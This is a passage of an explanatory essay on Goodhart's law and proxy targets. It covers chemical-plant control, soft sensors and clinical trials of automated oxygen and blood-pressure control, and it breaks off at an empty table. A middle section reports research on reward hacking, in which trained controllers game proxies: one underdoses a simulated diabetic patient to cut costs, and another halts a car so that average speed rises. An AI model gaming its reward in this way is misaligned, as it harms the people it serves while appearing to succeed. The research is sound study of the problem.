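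### Combining measurements

When no single measurement is good enough, a weighted combination may be. Put the measurements in a vector $y$ and hold $c=Hy$ constant, where $H$ is a matrix of weights that the engineer chooses. The null-space method, which Vidar Alstad and Skogestad devised, finds weights that cancel the disturbances. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala, in *Self-Optimizing Control*, a survey of the field, give the derivation:

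1. For each disturbance, calculate the optimal operating point and what the instruments would read there. For small disturbances the optimal readings shift in proportion: $\Delta y_{\text{opt}}=F\,\Delta d$.
2. The optimal value of the combination therefore shifts by $\Delta c_{\text{opt}}=HF\,\Delta d$.
3. Choose $H$ so that $HF=0$. The optimal value of $c$ is then the same for every small disturbance.
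4. If only one setting of the inputs brings $c$ to that value, a controller that holds $c$ there also holds the plant at its optimum, without any reading of $d$.

Such weights exist if there are at least as many independent measurements as inputs and disturbances combined, $n_y\ge n_u+n_d$. Cancelling each disturbance uses up one measurement, and one combination must remain for each input.

Skogestad applies the method to a petrol blend. A refinery mixes several streams to make 1 kg of petrol a second with an octane number of 98. The octane number of stream 3, a cheap one, can drift from 95 to 97, and nobody measures it. The total flow and the final octane number are active constraints, and the best blend uses none of a fourth stream. That leaves one free input. The optimal flows, in kilograms per second, are:

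| Octane number of stream 3 | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Stream 3 | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.260 | 0.196 | 0.544 | 13.72 cents |
| 97 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.725 | 12.60 cents |

$F$ contains the shifts in the three optimal flows per octane point, which are −0.0300, −0.0605 and +0.0905. With weights of 1, −0.496 and 0, the shifts sum to zero, because $-0.0300+0.496\times0.0605=0$. So the flow of stream 1 minus 0.496 times the flow of stream 2 has the same optimal value, 0.163, in both rows. If the controllers hold it there and keep the final octane number at 98, the flows move to their optimal values. Holding stream 1 alone at 0.26 would cost an extra 0.036 cents per kilogram, or about 11,000 dollars a year. Holding stream 2 at 0.196 would require a negative flow.

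This zero-loss result is in general exact only for small disturbances, because the method replaces curves with straight lines. It also covers only the disturbances that the engineer included in $F$, and only while the same constraints stay active. When prices change, somebody has to correct the setpoint. For example, a change in the price of stream 2 alters the best blend without changing any instrument reading.

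The method also ignores noise. The toy measurement $0.1(u-d)$ satisfies $HF=0$ on its own but still has a worst-case loss of 100. Subtracting four times the third toy measurement from the second gives $-20(u-d)$, which is the same quantity with 200 times the sensitivity. This reduces the worst-case loss to 0.0625, even with noise in both measurements. Later methods explicitly trade off disturbances against noise. With slightly different bounds on the noise, Jäschke and colleagues calculate a loss of 0.0425 for this pair and 0.0405 for the best combination of four measurements, so most of the improvement comes from adding the second measurement.

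### Soft sensors

Product quality is often the active constraint, and plants often have to estimate it. *Inferential Composition Control of a Distillation Column Using Active Disturbance Rejection Control* notes that many distillation columns rely on tray temperature alone. Other soft sensors combine many readings. *Machine learning-based prediction of polyvinyl alcohol product viscosity* describes one that predicts a polymer's viscosity at the end of a batch, so operators don't have to wait for the measurement. *GRAG-Net* estimates sulphur dioxide in refinery units that turn hydrogen sulphide into solid sulphur.

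Tray temperature stops tracking composition when the pressure drifts, because a rise in pressure raises the boiling points. At Wolff and Skogestad's 0.14 °C per percentage point, a pressure change that warms the tray by 0.5 °C produces the same reading as a loss of about 3.6 percentage points of the lighter component, so the controller increases the reflux even though purity hasn't fallen. A change of feed that introduces a third component can also make temperature unreliable, because mixtures with different purities can then boil at the same temperature.

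Equipment also changes with age. Deposits build up inside heat exchangers (fouling), so the same flows transfer less heat. *Data-Driven Fouling Detection in Refinery Preheat Train Heat Exchangers Using Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when models were trained on data from clean exchangers, their predicted outlet temperatures moved further and further from the actual ones. Catalysts lose activity, so a reactor at the same temperature converts less of its feed. In sulphur recovery, the remaining sulphur dioxide depends on the state of the catalyst as well as on the feed and the airflow. A soft sensor trained when the catalyst was fresh therefore becomes less accurate as the catalyst ages, even if every thermometer and flow meter is still accurate.

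Plants have little data from which to learn the new relation. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) reports that plants typically take a quality sample once per eight-hour shift or once a day. A year of operation therefore supplies at most about 1,100 labels. Fewer than a third of the soft sensors in the paper's survey update themselves as new samples arrive. Of the 534 publications it counted, only 13 reported industrial use, though companies may not publish what they run.

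In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a test environment based on a mineral thickener in Nanjing, a 50-metre-wide tank in which solids settle out of waste slurry. They trained seven types of model on normal operation to estimate the concentration of the settled slurry from flow and pressure readings. On new normal runs, every model accounted for more than 99.8% of the variation in concentration. When the researchers introduced hidden changes, such as different slurry properties or a fault in dosing the chemical that makes particles clump together, the models accounted for only 13–18% of the variation, and their average errors were at least 60 times as large.

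All seven models had nearly the same error, so a more sophisticated model would probably not have helped. The hidden changes barely showed in the readings that the models received, and no weighting of measurements can cancel a disturbance that doesn't affect them. The best model stayed almost as accurate when the load from upstream changed, a change that did show in the readings. Accuracy also fell less in a simulated penicillin fermentation, where process faults multiplied the average error by 2 to 3.5.

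Shahid, Zabiri and Taqvi (2025) simulated a distillation column in *An embedded KPI-based advisory framework for monitoring and diagnosis* and found that their soft sensor regained its accuracy by itself after short faults, but not after prolonged process faults. Plants can retrain a soft sensor or shift its output to match laboratory samples, but they first have to notice the error. Malik and Wicmandy (2026), writing in *Next-gen digital twins* for a company that sells refinery software, describe models that drift away from the real plant gradually and without clear warning.

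### The advantage over medicine, and its limits

In the invented hospital of the previous section, frailty affected both the proxy and survival, and nobody had recorded it. In a distillation column, feed composition similarly affects both tray temperature and profit, but the engineer has equations for both effects. The engineer can therefore calculate how profit changes when the feed changes and a controller holds the temperature constant, rather than comparing good and bad days in the plant's records. The calculation includes side effects, such as the extra energy the controller uses. Unlike a cardiologist, who cannot construct a heart rhythm that predicts survival, the engineer can replace a poor proxy with another measurement or a combination of several.

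This advantage depends on the model. Skogestad argues that model errors usually matter little, because the engineer uses the model only to choose the controlled variable, and the controller then responds to measurements from the real plant. This argument is convincing when the model has the right structure and somewhat wrong numbers, but it doesn't cover a missing disturbance or reaction. In Skogestad's reactor example, exchanging one substance in the feed can nearly reverse the ranking of the candidate variables. Jäschke and colleagues know of no systematic way to allow for a model with the wrong structure.

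Even a correct model may not be enough. *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which some function of the measurements is optimal for every disturbance, not just small ones, but warns that measured variables alone may not achieve this. Evidence from working plants is also thin. Jäschke and colleagues list dozens of processes to which researchers have applied the theory, almost all in simulation, so most of the savings reported in the literature are calculated rather than measured. In 2017 they knew of only one experiment, on a laboratory cooling system. Many plants hold self-optimizing variables constant, such as the ratio of two flows, but engineers mostly chose these variables by experience.

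The loss covers only what is included in $J$ or its constraints. Skogestad's profit formula for the propylene column has four terms, for the two products, the feed and the energy. It has no term for pump wear, so holding a controlled variable at its setpoint could wear out the pumps and still show almost no loss.

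## Why does optimising a proxy weaken its link to the outcome?

A profit formula that leaves out pump wear may do little harm while operators run the plant as they always have. Pump wear then hardly varies, so calculated and real profit rise and fall together. But an optimiser that searches thousands of operating points for a higher calculated profit will probably find some where the gain comes from running the pumps too hard. The formula hasn't changed, but it is now a worse guide to real profit because the optimiser is searching for high values of it.

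In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

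### Four mechanisms

Suppose a refinery tries 100 settings for one shift each and keeps the one with the highest yield according to a soft sensor. That setting is probably good, but the sensor probably also overestimated its yield. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this regressional mechanism unavoidable, because anyone who selects on an inexact measure also selects for its errors.

The extremal mechanism operates when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the outcome no longer holds. Sometimes the model was too simple, like a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. Sometimes the process or the instrument behaves differently at the extremes, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Oxygen saturation, for example, reaches its limit at 100%, when the haemoglobin is full, and the reading stays there however far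 the oxygen level in the blood rises. A controller that maximised saturation would therefore push infants into the range where the oximeter cannot detect excess oxygen.

In the causal mechanism, an intervention changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the outcome, which can happen even without extreme values. Doctors use temperature to help judge an infection, but paracetamol lowers the temperature without treating the infection, so a normal temperature is less reassuring in a patient who has taken it. If the drug also did harm, the result could be the surrogate paradox. Patients whose temperature is normal without paracetamol are healthier on average, so selection alone doesn't cause this problem. The problem can arise even when the original relationship was understood correctly, and Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills sited with an accurate wind map, which slow the wind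 once there are enough of them.

In the adversarial mechanism, people with their own aims weaken the link between the proxy and the outcome. If a company pays shift managers a bonus for low energy use per tonne, a manager can leave the most energy-intensive batches to the next shift, which improves the manager's figure without lowering the company's energy bill. Training a controller on a reward can have a similar effect without any intent, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward, including behaviour the designers never considered.

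### How far the correlation falls

Much of the theory starts from one equation, which writes the proxy $M$ as the outcome, or goal, $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of $M$ is then 2, and its correlation with the goal is $1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$, which most people would call strong. Goal and discrepancy vary equally, so on average each supplies half of any given proxy score. If a hospital chooses among a very large number of candidate dosing rules by their proxy scores, it gets:

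| Rules selected | Average proxy score | Average goal | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% by proxy | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% by proxy | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% by proxy | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The correlation falls because the selected rules have nearly the same proxy score. If $V$ is the variance of the proxy within the group, the correlation is

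$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+2}},$$

and $V$ drops from 2 among all the rules to 0.19 in the top 1%. The goal still varies as much as before around any given proxy score, so the small differences in score that remain are a poor guide to which rule is better.

The hospital still gains by selecting harder, because the average goal value keeps rising and is always half the average proxy score. Selecting on the goal itself would give an average of 2.67 in the top 1% instead of 1.88, so the hospital loses about 30% of the possible gain by using the imperfect proxy. Its only serious mistake would be to expect the goal to average 3.77, as the proxy does. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows the statistics can correct the estimate, in this case by halving the proxy score.

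Goal and discrepancy are often not independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let them have variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. If both are normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, then for a high threshold $m$ the average goal is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With $a=4$ and $b=1$, the average goal is 80% of the threshold when the covariance is 0, 71% when it is +1 and 100% when it is −1. A positive covariance means the proxy exaggerates the quality of good candidates, so more of a high score is discrepancy. In all three cases, the correlation shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, while the average goal keeps growing.

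### When the discrepancy has heavy tails

A normal distribution has light tails, so values ten standard deviations from the mean practically never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but not negligible. An instrument that is usually accurate but occasionally sticks at full scale has errors of roughly this kind.

Suppose that the hospital tests 10,000 dosing rules in a simulator. Each rule's score equals its true quality (normal, with mean 0 and variance 1), except that ten rules trigger a software bug, unrelated to quality, that adds 100 points. The top 1,000 rules by score have an average true quality of 1.74, and the top 100 have an average of 2.43. The top ten are the ten with the bug, so their expected quality is 0, no better than a random choice, even though the simulator scored the other 9,990 rules exactly right. If the bug affected only dangerous rules,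 the top ten would all be dangerous.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows how this can happen without a bug. It considers power-law distributions, in which doubling a large value makes it rarer by a fixed factor. If the discrepancy has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top values. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four results of stricter and stricter selection:

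| Case | Correlation between proxy and goal | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

The normal example is benign. The bug unrelated to quality resembles the weak case, and the bug that affects only dangerous rules resembles the strong case.

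When goal and discrepancy are independent, the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, the result is weak, and a thicker tail makes it worse. Dependence can reverse this. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. For a high threshold the average goal is then about

$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

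where $\eta$ is the smallest possible discrepancy and $b$ is now the shape of its tail, with a larger $b$ meaning a lighter tail. If $\eta=1$ and $m=10$, the average goal is about 0.01 when $b=3$ and 0.001 when $b=4$, so the lighter tail does more damage. A lighter tail makes large discrepancies rarer, and in this example one that large occurs only if the goal is even closer to zero.

A hospital therefore needs to know which patients a proxy is badly wrong for, as well as how often. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for surveys of how common heavy tails are in real applications. These would be more useful to a hospital or a plant than further theorems.

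### Why training helps at first and then hurts

Choosing from a fixed list is simpler than training a controller, whose behaviour changes step by step. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why training on a proxy can first improve performance on the true objective and then worsen it.

Their method describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. The frequencies are also the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, where the achievable policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space. Training moves the policy in that direction until it meets a face, and then along the face.

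The same geometry appears in a two-dimensional example. Suppose a plant processes rich ore, which earns 10 dollars a tonne, and poor ore, which loses 5 dollars a tonne. The reward is the total tonnage processed.

1. Both ores add equally to the tonnage, so training increases them equally. At 100 tonnes of each per day, the plant makes 500 dollars.
2. The mine cannot supply more than 100 tonnes of rich ore a day. From here on, only poor ore can raise the reward.
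3. At 100 tonnes of rich ore and 400 of poor ore, the plant reaches its capacity. Tonnage is at its maximum, and the plant loses 1,000 dollars a day.

If the directions of the proxy and the true objective are less than 90 degrees apart and training starts inside the solid, the first stretch of training always improves the true objective. Once the path runs along a face of the solid, the true objective may fall while the proxy continues to rise. This is less likely when the angle is smaller, but more likely with more optimisation because each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction.

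Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the fall occurs in small artificial worlds, including grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended each pair to make proxies at different distances from the true reward, and optimised the proxies with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. The effect was less severe when the policies gave less weight to future rewards. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it should not be used as an estimate of how often the fall occurs in hospitals or plants, where designers choose proxies deliberately.

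### Reward hacking and the simulated glucose controller

With 100 tonnes of rich ore and 150 tonnes of poor ore, the invented plant makes 250 dollars a day, which is below its peak but better than standing idle. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the term reward hacking only for policies that end up worse than a stated baseline, which they call the base policy. The base policy could be the present controller or usual clinical practice.

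In their definition, a reward $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward $R$ is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde R$ earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward over time, with later rewards discounted. The condition on correlation excludes rewards that never made sense. A controller rewarded for harming patients would harm them, but its reward was never a reasonable proxy for health. The definition also allows the proxy to be badly wrong in situations that the base policy rarely produces, and optimisation may lead into exactly those situations.

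Laidlaw and colleagues' medical example is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who depends on a machine for insulin. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose too high, and too much makes it dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). The simulator extends one that the FDA has approved. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes the controller as acting every five minutes, using the previous four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. For the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to imitate a PID controller that the simulator's original designers had tuned.

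The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk. The proxy counts only the patient's expected costs, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) confirms. In Pan and colleagues' account of the simulator, these are the costs of insulin and hospital visits. Under the base policy, lower costs went with lower risk, so the proxy met the definition. The true scores are negative, and closer to zero is better:

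| Policy | True score (health risk) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72,600 |
| Trained on the cost proxy | −599,000 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43,400 |

Optimising for cost made the health score more than eight times as bad as under the base policy. Training on health risk instead improved the score by 40%, so the learning method worked when the reward was health risk. The scores are medians of five training runs from different random starts. The standard deviation between runs was only 1,600 for the cost-trained policies, so one unlucky run does not explain their poor score.

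Small changes in dosing can accumulate into harm even if the dosing never looks strange at any single moment. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that is only somewhat more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues price a unit of insulin at 32 cents and a hospital visit for hypoglycaemia at 1,350 dollars, but hypoglycaemia becomes rarer when the patient gets too little insulin. If the proxy used the same prices, underdosing would save money on both insulin and hospital visits, and high glucose would add no cost.

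Pan and colleagues had earlier used this simulator with the proxy and the true reward swapped. Their proxy was health risk, and their true reward was cost, on behalf of a patient who cannot easily afford insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia but gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. Real patients care about both health risk and cost, so neither reward alone describes what they want.

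### Three ways to get a reward wrong

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards by the designer's mistake:

- A misweighted reward includes everything that matters but in the wrong proportions, such as a plant reward that counts profit and emissions but charges too little for emissions.
- An ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of commuting time.
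- A scope error measures over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets, and a hospital that counts deaths only until discharge misses those that follow.

They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings (road traffic, a pandemic, a video game and glucose control) and trained controllers of increasing power on them. The true reward dropped for five of the nine:

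| Error | Proxies tested | True reward dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are too small to show that one kind of error is worse than another. It is more worrying that in four of the five cases the true reward fell abruptly as the networks grew, a change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles where a slip road joins a highway. Smaller networks merged their car into the traffic, so tests on them would have given no hint that larger networks would stop it on the slip road. Stopping the car meant that the more numerous highway cars did not have to slow down, which raised the average speed. It also raised the average commute time, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

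The true reward can fall even when it is positively correlated with the proxy. Pan and colleagues checked this correlation in four of their settings and found it negative only for the speed reward, although the true reward had fallen in others too.

### Would a real controller get that far?

None of these results comes from a patient or a working plant. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking would occur, because they wanted to test a remedy, a penalty for departing from the base policy. Others stop training early or correct the reward using human preferences, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a reasonable-looking proxy can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

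A weak optimiser may never reach the region where the proxy fails. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical behaviour doesn't trigger the extremal mechanism, but optimising too hard takes a system out of the typical range. Pan and colleagues found some support for this in the traffic simulation. When they rounded the controller's actions to coarser steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward was higher. The simplest oxygen controllers are even weaker optimisers, because they follow a fixed formula instead of searching for new strategies and aim for the middle of a band instead of an extreme. A tight limit on actions can also help. If the owners of the invented plant had capped its intake at 200 tonnes a day, training would have stopped at the most profitable point.

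This defence doesn't cover the causal mechanism, which can do harm at moderate values of the proxy. The drugs in CAST, for example, caused extra deaths without any search for extreme values. Limiting each action also doesn't necessarily limit the combined effect of a series of actions. In the glucose simulation, doses close to the usual ones still took the patient far from the usual glucose levels. Limiting each dose protects the patient only if it also keeps the patient's condition within a range that doctors know to be safe.

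Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that under strong optimisation the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, because the milder forms require narrow conditions that a real discrepancy between proxy and outcome is unlikely to meet. They add that nobody can tell in advance at what point the proxy will fail. Their paper is about general-purpose AI and reports no experiment. The simulations give little support to the claim that the strong form is the default, since four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies and most of Karwowski and colleagues' did no damage. Maier and colleagues could reply that those optimisers were weak.

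The claim about the breaking point is more convincing for a hospital than for a plant, because an engineer with a sound model of the plant can calculate the point where improving the proxy further starts to reduce profit.

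## When bedside controllers hit their targets, do patients do better?

Simulated patients can only show that a proxy might fail. To find out whether it does, hospitals have run large trials of tighter control of oxygen, blood pressure, blood glucose and depth of anaesthesia. Most of the controllers in these trials aim for a range that doctors already use, and they usually reach it. Most of the trials have not detected a benefit to patients, and in one trial of 6,104 people tighter control led to more deaths.

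### Oxygen

Many infant ventilators now include software that controls oxygen automatically, though nurses can still adjust the oxygen. *Reducing Brain Injury of Preterm Infants in the Delivery Room* (Viaroli, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which 34 preterm infants each spent 24 hours under manual control and 24 hours with automation added. Automation raised median time in the target range from 61.4% to 71.2% and reduced nurses' adjustments from 77 to 52 a day.

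The gain was larger in *Closed-loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants* (Kaltsogianni, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), which studied 40 ventilated infants, most born at or near term. Their oxygen saturation was within a band of 92–96% for a median of 91% of the time under automated control, against 59% under manual control. The nurses mostly watched a bedside monitor whose sensor read one or two points higher than the ventilator's, but the researchers scored both groups by the ventilator's sensor, which the controller also used. Because the band was only four points wide, this difference may have reduced the time in range under manual control. It doesn't explain why infants under manual control spent 21% of the time above the band, since the nurses' monitor would have shown even higher readings.

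The infants on automated control did not come off oxygen sooner. Their median time on oxygen was 4.5 days, compared with 3 days for infants without automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small trial. Every infant in both groups survived.

Time in range also doesn't show whether saturation was too high or too low when it left the band. Kaltsogianni and colleagues cite some earlier studies in which infants spent less time below the band under automated control, and others in which they spent less time there under manual control. Low saturation is associated with death and high saturation with eye disease, so two controllers with the same time in range could expose infants to different risks.

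FiO2-C was the first trial large enough to look for an effect on such outcomes. König, Stauch and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial*, explain that automation was to start within about two days of birth and continue, while the infant needed breathing support, until preferably 32 weeks from the start of the pregnancy. An infant born at 26 weeks could therefore spend six weeks under automated control, whereas the earlier trials mostly lasted a day or two. Staff knew which infants had the controller, but the specialists who examined the infants' eyes did not. Franz and colleagues report these results for the 1,082 infants:

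| Outcome | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 9% | 9% |
| Necrotising enterocolitis | 5% | 7% |
| Chronic lung disease | 21% | 23% |
| Severe retinopathy | 18% | 19% |
| Any of these (primary endpoint) | 39% | 41% |

The unrounded figures are slightly lower with automation in every row. The primary endpoint was about 6.5% less common in relative terms, which is close to the bottom of the 6–25% range that the planners' assumptions implied, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. With the manual group's 41% as the baseline, the 97.5% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio (0.65 to 1.24) corresponds to a rate of about 31% to 47% with automation. The early stop widened this interval but did not bias the estimate, because nobody had looked at interim results.

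The review *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2025) warns that a controller may also cause harm by masking an infant's deterioration and so delaying urgent treatment. The FiO2-C results are somewhat reassuring, with 197 serious adverse events under automation and 192 under manual control. Four serious software incidents also occurred, apparently without harming any infant, and Franz and colleagues recommend testing the algorithms before routine use. They conclude that hospitals might safely use the controllers over long periods to reduce staff workload, which is at present the best reason to buy one.

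FiO2-C's second primary outcome is death or disability at age two. The last infants reached that age, counted from their due dates, in early 2026. In August 2026 the registry entry, *Effects of Closed-loop Automatic Control of FiO2 in Extremely Preterm Infants*, still listed the trial as active, and no two-year results had appeared. At one neonatal unit that had made automation standard care, children born before and after the change did not differ significantly in development at two, but other aspects of care may also have changed.

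Adults show a similar pattern so far. HealthDay's *Autonomous oxygen titration increases proportion of time in normoxemia* (2026) describes the SAVE-O2 AI trial, which compared automated with manual oxygen control in 300 patients over the first 72 hours after enrolment. The patients were in hospital with acute respiratory illness, trauma or burns, or for acute surgery. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, patients spent 9.2% of the time above 96% oxygen saturation with automated control and 29.1% with manual control. Short-term clinical outcomes were similar in the two groups.

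Blood oxygen saturation may be too indirect a measure of oxygen in the brain, which doctors can estimate by shining near-infrared light through the skull. In the SafeBoosC II trial, which Viaroli and colleagues summarise, treatment guided by this estimate reduced the burden of low and high brain oxygen in preterm infants by 58%. Long-term outcomes did not differ, but the trial was too small to settle whether the treatment improves them. Its much larger successor, SafeBoosC-III, has not shown a reduction in death or severe brain injury either, according to *Cerebral Oximetry in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2026).

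### Blood pressure during surgery

Patients whose blood pressure drops during an operation are more likely to suffer kidney or heart damage or die afterwards. The usual alarm level is a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of 65 mmHg. The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), a commercial product of Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to warn the anaesthetist before pressure falls that far.

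The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) estimates a patient's risk of hypotension, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. A sensor in an artery or a cuff around a finger records the pressure wave of each heartbeat, and an algorithm converts features of the wave into a number from 0 to 100, where a higher number means a higher risk. The monitor sounds an alert at 85 and displays measurements that help identify the cause, such as too little fluid, a weak heartbeat or relaxed blood vessels. The anaesthetist then completes the control loop by deciding whether to give fluid or a drug.

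The algorithm predicted hypotension less well than it first appeared to. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, attribute this to how the training data were selected. The developers took their examples of safe moments from periods when pressure was above 75 mmHg, so pressures between 65 and 75 appeared only when hypotension was about to follow. The algorithm could therefore score well by treating any pressure in that range as a sign of coming hypotension. In a real operation, however, pressure often dips to 70 and recovers.

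The resulting index rises almost exactly as the pressure already on the screen falls. In 100 surgical patients, the rank correlation between HPI and current pressure was −0.99. The index passes 85 when pressure is roughly 71–73 mmHg. Michard and colleagues estimate that one to two thirds of alerts are false. The exact share is hard to measure in ordinary use, because an anaesthetist who responds to a correct alert may prevent the hypotension and make the alert look false.

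Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, avoided this difficulty by using recordings from 91 operations in which the clinicians could not see the index. The monitor shows a pop-up warning once the index has stayed at 85 or more for 40 seconds. Hypotension followed 56% of these warnings, about two and a half minutes later on average. It followed only 27% of alarms set to sound as soon as pressure fell below 72 mmHg. But the pressure alarms performed much like the pop-ups when the researchers gave them the same 40-second delay, so the advantage had come from the delay, which could be added to any monitor.

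An alert that only restates the current blood pressure can still prompt earlier treatment. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which care guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) shortened hypotension by about ten minutes. *Year in Review 2025* (Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 150 people having lung surgery, in which HPI-guided treatment reduced the number and total duration of hypotensive episodes. However, acute kidney injury affected 5 of 75 patients with HPI and 3 of 71 without it, too few cases to show a difference in either direction.

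Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues ran the large trial themselves, with 917 patients having major abdominal surgery at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. In the HPI group, an index above 80 triggered a set treatment protocol. The comparison group received their hospital's usual care, without HPI. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the HPI group and 7.0% of the comparison group (risk ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Complications of any kind occurred in 31.9% and 29.7%, respectively, and about 1% of each group died within 30 days.

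The trial cannot show that preventing hypotension fails to protect the kidneys, because the researchers did not assess hypotension. They argued that earlier studies had already established the effect on blood pressure, but those studies took place elsewhere, and in this trial nobody observed in the operating theatre whether anaesthetists followed the protocol. The device did change treatment, since 89% of the HPI group received drugs to support blood pressure, compared with 77% of the others, and the median dose of ephedrine was 30 mg instead of 18 mg. In *Beyond the numbers*, a commentary on the trial, da Hora Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) add that experienced hospitals may already have controlled blood pressure so well that the alerts could improve it only slightly.

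Trials of blood pressure targets avoid this gap because they test the proxy directly, without a prediction device. The best recent one is IMPROVE-multi (2025), which the trial-appraisal website Critical Care Reviews describes in detail. Before surgery, 1,134 high-risk patients at 15 German university hospitals wore a blood pressure monitor overnight. Anaesthetists then kept half of them at or above their own average night-time pressure, typically about 84 mmHg, and the rest at or above the usual 65 mmHg.

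The higher, individual targets had a large effect on the proxy. The median patient's exposure to pressure below 65 mmHg, measured as the depth of the drop multiplied by its duration, was 6 mmHg-minutes with individual targets and 48 with the usual one. Yet 33.5% of patients with individual targets suffered kidney injury, heart damage, cardiac arrest or death within a week, compared with 30.5% of patients with the usual target (risk ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.30). By chance, more patients in the first group had chronic high blood pressure (54% against 47%), which may have put the individual targets at a slight disadvantage.

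POISE-3, a trial with 7,490 patients, compared a blood pressure target of at least 80 mmHg during surgery with one of at least 60, along with different rules for patients' usual blood pressure tablets. Major vascular complications occurred in 13.9% and 14.0% of patients, respectively. In PRETREAT, treating high-risk patients before their blood pressure fell reduced hypotension but did not reduce disability six months later.

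In contrast, a smaller French trial of 298 patients, INPRESS (2017), found less organ dysfunction when clinicians kept systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) close to the patient's normal value. It occurred in 38% of those patients, compared with 52% of the others. But the two groups also received different drugs, mainly noradrenaline in one and ephedrine in the other, so the pressure target may not have caused the difference.

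### Blood glucose in intensive care

Glucose supplied the earliest large warning. Critically ill people often develop high blood glucose even if they have never had diabetes, and those with higher readings die more often. In 2001, a trial in Leuven, Belgium, reported that using insulin to bring glucose down to normal levels cut deaths in a surgical intensive care unit by more than 40%. Hospitals in many countries adopted the target. Two much larger trials followed:

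| Trial | Patients | Tight target (mg/dL) | Comparison | Deaths, tight | Deaths, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
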